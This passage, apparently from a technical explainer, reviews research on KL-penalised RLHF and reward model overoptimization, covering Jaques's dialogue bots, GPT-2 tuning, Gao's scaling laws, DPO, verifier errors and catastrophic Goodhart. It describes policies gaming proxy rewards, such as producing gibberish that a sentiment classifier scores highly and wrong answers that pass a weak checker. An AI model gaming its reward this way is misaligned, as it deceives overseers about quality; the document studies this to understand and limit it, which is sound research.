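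This protection depends on how well the reference represents the logged data. The log p term favours tokens that are probable under one language model, but dozens of other models wrote the logged replies. Jaques and colleagues therefore also tried a reference that averaged several of those models, but people rated the resulting chatbot about the same as the one trained with a single-model reference.

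Jaques and colleagues combined the KL penalty with a pessimistic estimate of future reward, which they obtained using dropout. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally only during training, to prevent overfitting. If it stays on afterwards, repeated passes over the same input give different estimates, which should vary more where the network has seen little data. They made five passes and kept the lowest estimate for each token. If the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages 1.16 standard deviations below their mean. This lowers the estimate by about 0.12 for a familiar token with a standard deviation of 0.1, and by about 1.16 for an unfamiliar token with a standard deviation of 1.

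The usual way to get such a lower bound was to train separate networks and take the smaller estimate. That takes more memory and computation, and it was unclear how to make the networks independent when they would all start from the same pretrained model. The dropout estimates aren't independent either. If every dropout pass overestimates a token's value by about 3, the minimum is also about 3 too high.

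### People's ratings of the chatbots

To compare the methods, Jaques and colleagues recruited 90 online workers to chat with the bots and rate them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, so total scores could range from 5 to 35. They repeated the study the next year with 45,179 exchanges and 80 new workers. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) also reports ratings for the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning. The last column of the table shows the reward each bot received from its users in the second study, standardised so that 0 is the average.

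| Chatbot | Total rating, 2019 | Total rating, 2020 | Reward drawn from users, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model only | – | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with dropout bound | 11.07 | 9.38 | −0.12 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.58 | 10.17 | −0.20 |
| KL-control, Q version | 13.98 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| KL-control, Ψ version | 14.67 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

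In both studies, KL-control scored significantly better than the other reinforcement learning methods. The dropout bound made little difference without KL-control. Plain Q-learning collected reward easily by asking a question every turn and filling all 30 available tokens, with phrases like "where did you say to me?". The KL-control bots used more plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful.

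The poor result for batch-constrained Q-learning is weak evidence about the original method. Fujimoto's version was for continuous actions such as motor forces. Jaques and colleagues adapted it to tokens by sampling candidates from the pretrained model, but they had to leave out the adjustment step, which they acknowledge may be essential. They also found that the adapted version's Q-network drifted away from the pretrained model during training and ranked ordinary replies unrealistically, and sampling sensible candidates doesn't help much if they are then ranked badly. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced a different discrete version, which beat all the earlier algorithms in tests on fixed batches of Atari data.

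KL-control made offline training much less harmful, but people still rated the two KL-control bots 4 to 5 points lower overall than the pretrained model, even though the bots drew more reward from their users. In 2019, Jaques and colleagues had mentioned only in a footnote that reinforcement learning increased the reward but not the quality ratings. By the 2020 study, they had restricted the reward to signals that tracked users' upvotes and downvotes in the logged conversations, and ratings still fell when they trained on it. This looks like an early case of overoptimization, although the small dataset probably contributed. Jaques and colleagues point out that the largest gap was in diversity, and suggest that the bots had narrowed to a few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in the data. A bot rewarded only for avoiding repetition scored 15.48, close to the pretrained model.

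### GPT-2 and the penalised reward

Ziegler and colleagues replaced hand-designed signals with a reward model. They started from the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 and trained it on four tasks: continuing book passages in a positive tone, continuing them with vivid description, summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset), and summarising news articles. Labelers saw four responses to the same prompt and picked the best. The reward model learned from these choices through a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of choosing response i, with reward rᵢ, is exp(rᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all four.

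PPO then trained the policy to maximise

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π₀ is the language model before reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled the reward model so that its scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on the reference policy's own responses. This gives β a definite meaning. At β = 0.1, which they used for news summaries, each nat of divergence costs a tenth of the reward's normal standard deviation.

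*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* gives three reasons for the KL penalty. It acts as an entropy bonus, it keeps the policy from moving too far from the range where the reward model is valid, and on the two style tasks it is part of the task definition. Labelers on those tasks judged only how positive or descriptive a continuation was, so the reward model wasn't trained to judge whether the text was coherent or on topic. The penalty was meant to preserve those qualities by keeping the policy close to the reference model.

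After the model was tuned on 5,000 comparisons, labelers preferred its descriptive continuations to the original model's 86% of the time, and its positive ones 88% of the time. Another 15,000 comparisons brought no improvement. For positive tone, Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on the scores of an existing sentiment classifier, which had learned from Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) reports that a rebuilt version of the system had nearly identical learning curves on the style tasks, although the engineers had to use similar data in place of some files that OpenAI had lost.

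### Adjusting β to reach a target

Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

error = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

Suppose the target is 6 nats, as it was for descriptive text, and the measured divergence is 9 nats while β is 0.1. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller cuts to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.102. If the divergence had been 6.3 nats, the error would have been 0.05 and β would have risen by 0.5% to 0.1005. The limit stops one noisy measurement from changing β sharply, but an error that stays at 0.2 or more still doubles β in 35 updates. With one adjustment per batch, that is less than 2% of a style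 run, which had about 1,950 batches.

This controller sets a budget for the entire run, whereas PPO's adaptive penalty controls the size of each step. The models generated text at a reduced temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely. The controller needs consistent measurements, so the code has to compute log-probabilities at that same temperature. In an informal test without this correction, Hugging Face found that the KL rose faster than expected and performance got worse.

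A controller can keep the policy at a target KL divergence, but it doesn't determine whether that target is safe. Ziegler and colleagues set the targets by hand, at 6 nats for description and 10 for positive tone. Ten nats is a large distance for a 24-token continuation. It means that the tuned model's samples are, on a log-scale average, about 22,000 times as probable under that model as under the original. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* still implements the 2019 rule, but Lambert notes that TRL, a popular training library, has deleted its version and that most developers now use a small fixed β or no penalty.

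KL also doesn't determine how much reward a policy has gained. Ziegler and colleagues treated the sentiment classifier's score as the true reward, so they could estimate the best possible policy at a given KL, π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, by reweighting many continuations sampled from the original model. After 2 million training samples, the length of their main runs, PPO's reward was well below the optimum for the same KL. Much longer training closed most of the gap. They couldn't estimate the optimum at the largest divergences, because continuations that are likely under the optimal policy are too rare among the original model's samples.

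### Removing the penalty and reversing its sign

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model on the sentiment classifier's score with no KL penalty. For every prompt they show, the model produced the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!". The classifier scored this output at about +8, or a 99.97% probability of being positive. The classifier had been trained to tell good product reviews from bad ones and had probably never seen text like this.

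They then added an entropy bonus, again without a reference. The outputs varied more but were still gibberish, with phrases such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and the score was again about +8. This experiment shows the separate effects of the two terms in Jaques's objective. The −log π term prevented the collapse to one string, but without log p nothing favoured real sentences over nonsense.

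A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code showed what happens when the KL penalty works but the reward is wrong. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. They said this would normally have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model learned to produce negative text while staying close to natural language. The researchers had told labelers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the prompt. They were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested that any labeler should be able to halt a run, as any worker can stop a Toyota production line.

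The reward model was probably accurate about this text, since labelers had consistently marked it down. The failure came from how the code used the score. Staying near the reference didn't help because GPT-2 could already write fluent explicit text, so the penalty only made the output more readable. A KL limit gives little protection against bad responses that the reference model can easily produce.

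### Moving the data to the policy

The penalty keeps the policy near the reward model's training data. Ziegler and colleagues also tried updating that data as the policy changed, by collecting new comparisons of its current responses throughout training. This gives the reward model a correction that an offline Q-learner lacks. If the policy starts to often produce a response that the reward model overrates, labelers see it and mark it down.

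The three-response example shows how much this can change what labelers see. The reference produces response C, which the proxy badly overrates, with a probability of 0.1%, so only 0.4% of four-way comparisons of the reference's responses would include it. At β = 1 the policy produces C about 9% of the time, so 31% of four-way comparisons of the policy's responses would include it. New labels therefore concentrate on the errors that the policy is exploiting, and nobody has to identify those errors in advance.

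Ziegler and colleagues collected labels fastest at the start. After n of N training episodes, the number of labels they required was

L₀ + (L − L₀) [1 − (1 − n/N)²],

where L₀ is the number before training and L is the final total. Three-quarters of the labels that arrived during training therefore came in the first half. If the labelers fell behind, training paused. The system retrained the reward model 19 times during each run, starting again from the original language model and using all the labels so far.

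Fresh labels made little difference on the style tasks. Labelers split 50–50 for positive tone and 52–48 for description between policies trained with fresh labels and offline policies, which were trained only with comparisons of the original model's responses. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that language models need very few examples to recognise a tone. Summarising was harder, and fresh labels helped. When each policy was trained with 60,000 labels, labelers preferred the one with fresh labels on TL;DR posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table, which also gives 65% for news articles. The offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate.

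Even the lower figure is a clear preference, but the fresh labels may not explain all of it. It comes from comparing individual training runs, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that runs varied considerably. On TL;DR, for example, a policy trained on 60,000 labels beat one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. The summarisation runs also used a fixed β, so the two policies may have ended at different distances from the reference. Both policies were trained with the penalty, so the experiment doesn't show whether fresh labels could have replaced it.

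New labels can't correct the labelers' own mistakes. The TL;DR policy copied 71% of its sentences whole from the post, and the news policy copied 98% from the article. Copying kept the summaries accurate. The researchers found no unsupported statements in 26 of 30 TL;DR summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on each. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time on TL;DR and 84% on news, and they liked copies of the first three sentences even more, but the researchers disagreed with them. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) suggests that labelers, who wanted to work quickly, made a rule of choosing whichever summary copied from the source. In that case the reward model was accurately predicting the wrong preference, and more labels from the same people would have reinforced it.

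Collecting labels during training also made quality control harder. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and by the time the labeling company identified a careless worker, the reward model had often already trained on some of that worker's choices. A bug in any part of the system could stop all of it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed a compromise in which researchers collect a large batch of comparisons, train the reward model, freeze it while the policy trains, and then collect the next batch from the new policy. This leaves time to check the labels, but the reward model is again fixed while the policy changes during each round, so researchers have to decide how far the policy can safely move before the next batch.

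## Measuring how true reward rises and falls with KL divergence

How far a policy can safely move depends on where true reward stops rising, and finding that point requires measuring true reward many times in many runs. Human comparisons are too expensive for this, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people and fitted curves to the rise and fall of its scores.

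### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues' "gold model" had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to make GPT-3 follow instructions. For each of 100,000 pairs of responses, it labelled the higher-scoring response as preferred. They held back 10,000 of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. In the main runs, they optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model, but never trained the policy on those gold scores. On the reported scale, the initial policy averages 0 and gold scores have a standard deviation of 1.

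This design treats the gold model as always right, so it leaves out labelers' own mistakes, such as the liking for copied sentences that spoiled the GPT-2 summaries. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation. One of their examples, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows that gold reward is not quite true reward. Out of 10 responses, a 12-million-parameter proxy scored the correct answer, "A sponge", highest, and the gold model gave it 0.48. Out of 100, the proxy's top choice was a description of a tornado, which it rated much higher than the sponge and the gold model rated −0.34. Out of 30,000, the top choice was about a pothole, and the gold model gave it 0.55, more than the sponge.

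### The KL cost of choosing the best of n

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. It changes no parameters, but it still defines a new policy, whose KL divergence from the initial policy is easy to calculate.

Let u be the fraction of the initial policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, so that is also the ratio of its probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. The average log-ratio is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, which is −1/n for the best of n. Therefore

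KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. For large n, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula in much this way. The formula relies on the assumption that responses practically never repeat. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that in general it is only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely responses, best-of-n sampling almost always gives the better one as n grows. Its KL divergence from the original model then approaches log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact as long as n² times the probability of the most common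 response is far below 1. At n = 60,000, every response would have to be much rarer than one in 3.6 billion. Long answers usually are that rare, but a short one like "A sponge" surely isn't, so the KL values at large n are probably too high for prompts with short answers.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues also trained the policy with PPO, without a reference penalty except in one experiment. For both methods, gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

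Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are fitted to the data, and β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast gold reward rises, and β sets how soon it starts to fall.

True reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so at the peak log d = α/β − 1 and d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting these values into R gives the height of each peak, and solving R = 0 gives the value of d at which the whole gain has disappeared.

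| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at d = | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 4 times the peak KL | about 7.4 times the peak KL |

The KL divergence at which true reward peaks in reinforcement learning is hard to predict because it depends exponentially on α/β. The peak is at 55 nats when α/β is 3 and at 148 nats when it is 3.5.

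The best-of-n curve is better supported than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data up to n = 1,000, then extended the experiment to n = 60,000, where the curve still predicted gold reward well. They chose the reinforcement learning form by trying several and keeping the one that fitted and extrapolated best. That form can't be right near zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite.

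Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can explain why gold reward rises more slowly than proxy reward, but not why it falls. Suppose the proxy equals the gold reward plus such noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance. A response that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is then, on average, 1 point above average in gold reward, so choosing higher proxy scores still improves gold reward. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to out-of-distribution responses. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Another possible cause, covered by later theorems, is noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution.

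### Larger proxies, more comparisons and larger policies

Larger proxies gave higher gold reward. In reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew. By the formulas above, a smaller β means that gold reward peaks at a higher value and at a larger KL divergence. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's size.

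More comparisons helped too, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons lowered this only to 0.686, and four passes lowered it to 0.684, with no gain in gold reward. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reached 0.655 and gave clearly better results, so the proxies needed new examples rather than more training steps. Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how α and β depend on the amount of data.

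"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" compares only two policy sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from training. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although Gao et al. had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

### A penalty that acted like early stopping

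Gao and colleagues trained a policy against a proxy, each with 1.2 billion parameters, at several weights of the reference penalty. A heavier penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner. Surprisingly, the gold reward at any given KL was the same whatever the weight, so training without a penalty and stopping at the right KL would have done just as well.

The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL. This agrees with the theory, since the optimal penalised policy earns the most proxy reward possible for its distance from the reference. But the gold reward at a given KL did not rise, so the gap between the two widened. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

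A KL limit may still be useful. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that stopping at a KL threshold is itself a form of KL regularization. The result shows that one way of enforcing the limit was no better than another in this setting. Either way, someone has to choose the limit, and without a gold model they can't read it off a curve.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's defaults. They also note that PPO's own limit on each update slows drift from the initial policy, so even the runs with no reference penalty were partly constrained. They don't know why this indirect limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty.

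Sources disagree on whether a heavier KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL. Lambert writes in *Over Optimization* that it does, contrary to what Gao and colleagues measured, but cites no experiment for the claim. Penalties have helped in some later work, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports better results when the reference policy is reset during training than when it stays fixed.

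### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimization

PPO needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, and it diverged much further before gold reward began to fall. Best-of-n only selects from the initial policy's own responses, so its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy the last one produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward rather than KL, the two methods' curves were much more similar, although PPO's peaked higher.

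Changes unrelated to quality can also increase a policy's KL. Suppose a model opens its answers with one of 20 equally likely greetings, and training makes it always use the same one. This adds log 20, or 3.0 nats, of KL, about as much as choosing the best of 53 responses, and may leave both rewards unchanged. Conversely, a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot while adding very little KL. Gao and colleagues conclude that reward follows clean trends with KL within one method, but that KL is a poor way to compare methods.

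In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared two groups of policies trained with the same loss function. One group learned from a fixed set of comparisons, and the other learned from its own fresh responses, ranked by a preference model trained on those comparisons. On four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat, gold-model win rates rose and then fell for both groups as KL increased. At equal KL, the policies that learned from their own responses generally did better, and their win rates peaked higher. A KL limit that suits one training method may therefore be too tight or too loose for another.

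### The same curve without a reward model

The usual account of overoptimization blames a reward model that gives bad scores to unfamiliar responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has no separate reward model, so one might expect it to avoid the problem. It starts from the reward-tilted reference, π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives β log [π(y)/π₀(y)] plus a constant for each prompt. Putting that into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels the constant and leaves a loss that trains the policy directly on comparisons:

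loss = −log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] )

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's logistic loss with a squared loss and a hinge loss respectively. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries at seven values of β, and GPT-4 compared the results with the dataset's own summaries. Win rates again rose and then fell as KL increased. With loose KL limits, the models did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO.

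Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning curve fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve, fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that many different policies can minimize the DPO loss. Suppose three responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. The loss is lowest when the policy gives those two equal probability. A policy that gives them 50% each achieves this, but so does one that gives them 1% each and gives 98% to the third response, which no labeler saw. In ordinary RLHF, the policy exploits the errors a reward model makes when extrapolating, whereas in DPO the policy itself extrapolates. *Mitigating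 Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) offers a similar hypothesis, that direct alignment methods restrain the policy only on responses from old data and not on those it now produces.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) used an 11-billion-parameter gold model to score policies trained with several direct losses. Similar to the early-stopping result, runs using DPO's loss with different β fell on a single curve of win rate against KL. The losses all peaked at a similar win rate and KL. The choice of β still mattered, because a very large value kept the policy from reaching the peak and a very small one soon took it past the peak.

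### Retraining the proxy

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict the benefit of collecting new comparisons and retraining the proxy as the policy moves. If k rounds each cover a distance d/k, and α and β stay the same, the total gold reward is

k × (d/k)[α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the gain from retraining. It grows with k, but more and more slowly.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated rounds of RLHF with small open models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model, which stood in for true reward, had 7 billion. After one round, gold reward collapsed and turned negative beyond a KL of about 200 nats. After four rounds, it stayed positive at high KL, although some overoptimization remained and most methods improved little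 after the third round.

The best procedure broke both of the formula's assumptions. It trained each new proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far, so the proxy kept improving, and it restarted the policy from the supervised fine-tuned model each time, so the KL distances did not accumulate across rounds. Policies that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover once they had overoptimized, even with a better proxy. New comparisons seem to work best if the policy also discards what it learned by exploiting the old proxy's errors.

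### Data budgets and newer judges

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing law for the amount of data. They assume that response quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. However good its information, a policy within K nats of the reference can then gain at most σ√(2K). Data impose a second ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which only a fraction p are relevant to a given prompt, and the best of those can't be expected to stand out by much. Together these give

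gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Loosening the KL limit beyond about log(pM) brings no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify raising the limit by at most about 2.3 nats. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so we can calculate how this limit grows with the number of comparisons but not its actual value.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For the smallest proxy, peak gold reward followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, against 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Plain log M fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the square root is hard to confirm for that proxy, but its advantage was clearer for the larger ones. The experiment selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy. The theory describes only the height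 of the peak. Its proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, and optimising such a proxy makes true reward level off without ever declining.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies using a newer kind of proxy, a language model that reads two stories and writes a verdict. They used DPO to train each policy on fresh pairs of its own stories, and a 32-billion-parameter gold judge rated the policies on the Elo scale used in chess. In these short runs, a strong KL limit mostly prevented useful learning. Weaker regularization generally raised peak ratings over the range they tried, from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002, although β = 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. At β = 0.002, the recorded KL was still below 1.

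Their other results complicate the 2022 findings. Among policies trained by judges that reason before giving a verdict, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion one at about step 320, so the larger policy did seem to overoptimize sooner in this case. A judge's accuracy on held-out comparisons also poorly predicted its usefulness in training. Reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but judges that answered directly produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings.

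The gold judge also answered directly and came from the same model family as those judges, so it may share some of their preferences. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from two of the settings, it preferred the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 cases. In one of these settings, when the direct judge's policy had its highest gold rating, 94% of its stories began with the same line.

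## When a small KL divergence still permits large reward errors

With a gold model, researchers can find the KL divergence at which true reward peaks. Without one, a developer needs to know in advance what a KL limit guarantees. The guarantee is a cap on how common any kind of response can become. Suppose the reference policy produces some kind of response, such as one that exploits a particular reward error, with probability q, and the target policy produces it with probability p. Sorting all responses into two groups, those of this kind and the rest, can't increase the divergence between the policies, so

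p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] ≤ KL(π‖π₀).

If the reference policy produces a group of responses once in a million samples, a KL limit of 0.1 nats allows the updated policy to raise the group's total probability to about 1.2%. A limit of 1 nat allows 9.5%, and 10 nats, the target that Ziegler and colleagues set for positive tone, allows 76%. A policy can reach these limits by multiplying the probability of every response in the group by the same factor and scaling down all other probabilities by a common factor. Rarity gives limited protection because the KL divergence grows only with its logarithm. If the reference policy produced the group once in a billion samples, 1 nat would still allow 5.9%.

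*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) applies a simpler bound to verifiable rewards, where a hack is a wrong response that the automatic checker accepts. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of a hack can change from its value under the reference policy by at most √(KL/2), which is 10 percentage points at 0.02 nats. The bound therefore guarantees a low hack rate only if the KL divergence is small and the reference policy rarely hacks. If the reference policy already hacks 30% of the time, a KL divergence of 1.1 nats is enough to reach 98%.

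A reference penalty with a typical weight may not keep the divergence that small. Moya and colleagues show that under exact gradient ascent from the reference, with a reward of 0 or 1, the KL divergence can't exceed (1 − p₀)/β, where p₀ is the initial acceptance rate and β is the penalty weight. With p₀ = 0.5 and β = 0.01, this bound is 50 nats.

The penalty also limits only the size of the change, not its direction. Suppose all the correct accepted answers became hacks (wrong answers that the checker accepts) and all the hacks became correct. The checker's verdicts, the penalty and the training run would stay the same. An update that reduced hacks in one case would reduce correct answers in the other, so no method that uses only the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. Moya and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model to replace digits according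 to rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. They first fine-tuned it on a mixture that included 30% correct responses and 30% hacks. GRPO then raised acceptance to 99.4%, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct. When training also used the true labels of accepted responses, 97.2% of answers were correct. With labels for only a quarter of the accepted responses, 95.2% were correct.

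### Heavy-tailed errors

A checker that awards 0 or 1 can't score a hack above a correct answer, so a hack has to become common before it affects the average reward much. A learned reward may have no upper limit. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a few rare responses get enormous scores. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error, and examine how these quantities are distributed over the reference policy's responses.

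The answer depends on the tail of the distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

e^(at) P(X > t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0.

Power laws such as 1/t² and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

By Theorem 1, if the reference distribution of a quantity is heavy-tailed, there are other distributions with an arbitrarily high average and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. To prove this, Kwa and colleagues pick a high threshold t and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t, for some constant c. Because the values beyond the threshold are all greater than t, the average rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × (−log P(X > t)). For a heavy tail, −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than any multiple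 of t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and the new policy puts a probability of 10/t on that tail. At t = 1,000, such errors go from one response in a million to one in a hundred. They average 2,000, so the mean error rises by about 20, for 0.08 nats. The same construction gives very different prices for lighter tails:

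| Probability of exceeding t | Rise in mean and KL cost at t = 1,000 | Rise in mean and KL cost at t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t² (heavy) | 20 for 0.08 nats | 20 for 0.00015 nats |
| e^(−t) (exponential) | 10 for 9.9 nats | 10 for 10 nats |
| Standard normal | 10 for about 5,000 nats | 10 for about 5 million nats |

Theorem 2 shows that when the reward has a light tail, bounding the KL divergence also bounds the average reward, which returns to the reference's average as the divergence goes to zero. The proof uses the fact that multiplying each probability by an exponential of the reward, as the reward-tilted reference does, raises the average with the least KL divergence. The average stays finite under a mild enough tilt if the tail is light, but if the tail is heavy, even the mildest tilt makes the sum Z infinite. The penalised objective then has no optimum at any β, because some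 policies have arbitrarily high average proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

Theorem 3 applies the construction to language models. A response's score depends only on the finished text, and each token extends that text, so next-token probabilities can reproduce any chosen distribution over full responses. Kwa and colleagues raise the probability of all responses that score above t by one factor and lower the rest by another. The divergence between the two policies then equals the divergence between their score distributions, which Theorem 1 shows can be made as small as desired.

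Kwa and colleagues call the combined result catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If true reward is light-tailed and errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy's proxy reward can grow without limit while its KL divergence from the reference goes to zero. Theorem 2 shows that its true reward then ends up no higher than the reference's. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured set in after the policy had moved far from the reference. In catastrophic Goodhart, the policy still behaves like the reference almost all the time, and training only adds an occasional absurd response.

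### Why light, independent errors are less dangerous

By Theorem 4, if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β goes to zero. The tilt exp(U/β) is the product of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so under independence the policy raises V exactly as much as it would if V were the whole reward. Raising X adds to the KL divergence but doesn't lower V. If V and X are both normal with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 1 nat improves true reward by 1 standard deviation, compared with 1.41 for a perfect reward model.

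Replacing the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only responses scoring above a threshold doesn't remove the problem. Kwa and colleagues found that the outcome still depends on whether the reward errors are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. A very high score usually comes from one extreme error if the errors are heavy-tailed, but from a combination of high quality and an error that raises the score if they are light-tailed.

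Whether errors are independent of true reward matters as much as how heavy their tails are. In one of their examples, true reward is standard normal. Responses within 1 standard deviation of the average get normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get no error. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward. But a response that scores 10 is far more likely to be an ordinary one with a large error than one whose true reward is 10. However high the score required for selection, the average true reward of the selected responses is no more than about 1.

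### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked approximately normal. An outlier made the distribution of Starling's scores on random tokens ambiguous, but random tokens are a poor stand-in for a reference policy.

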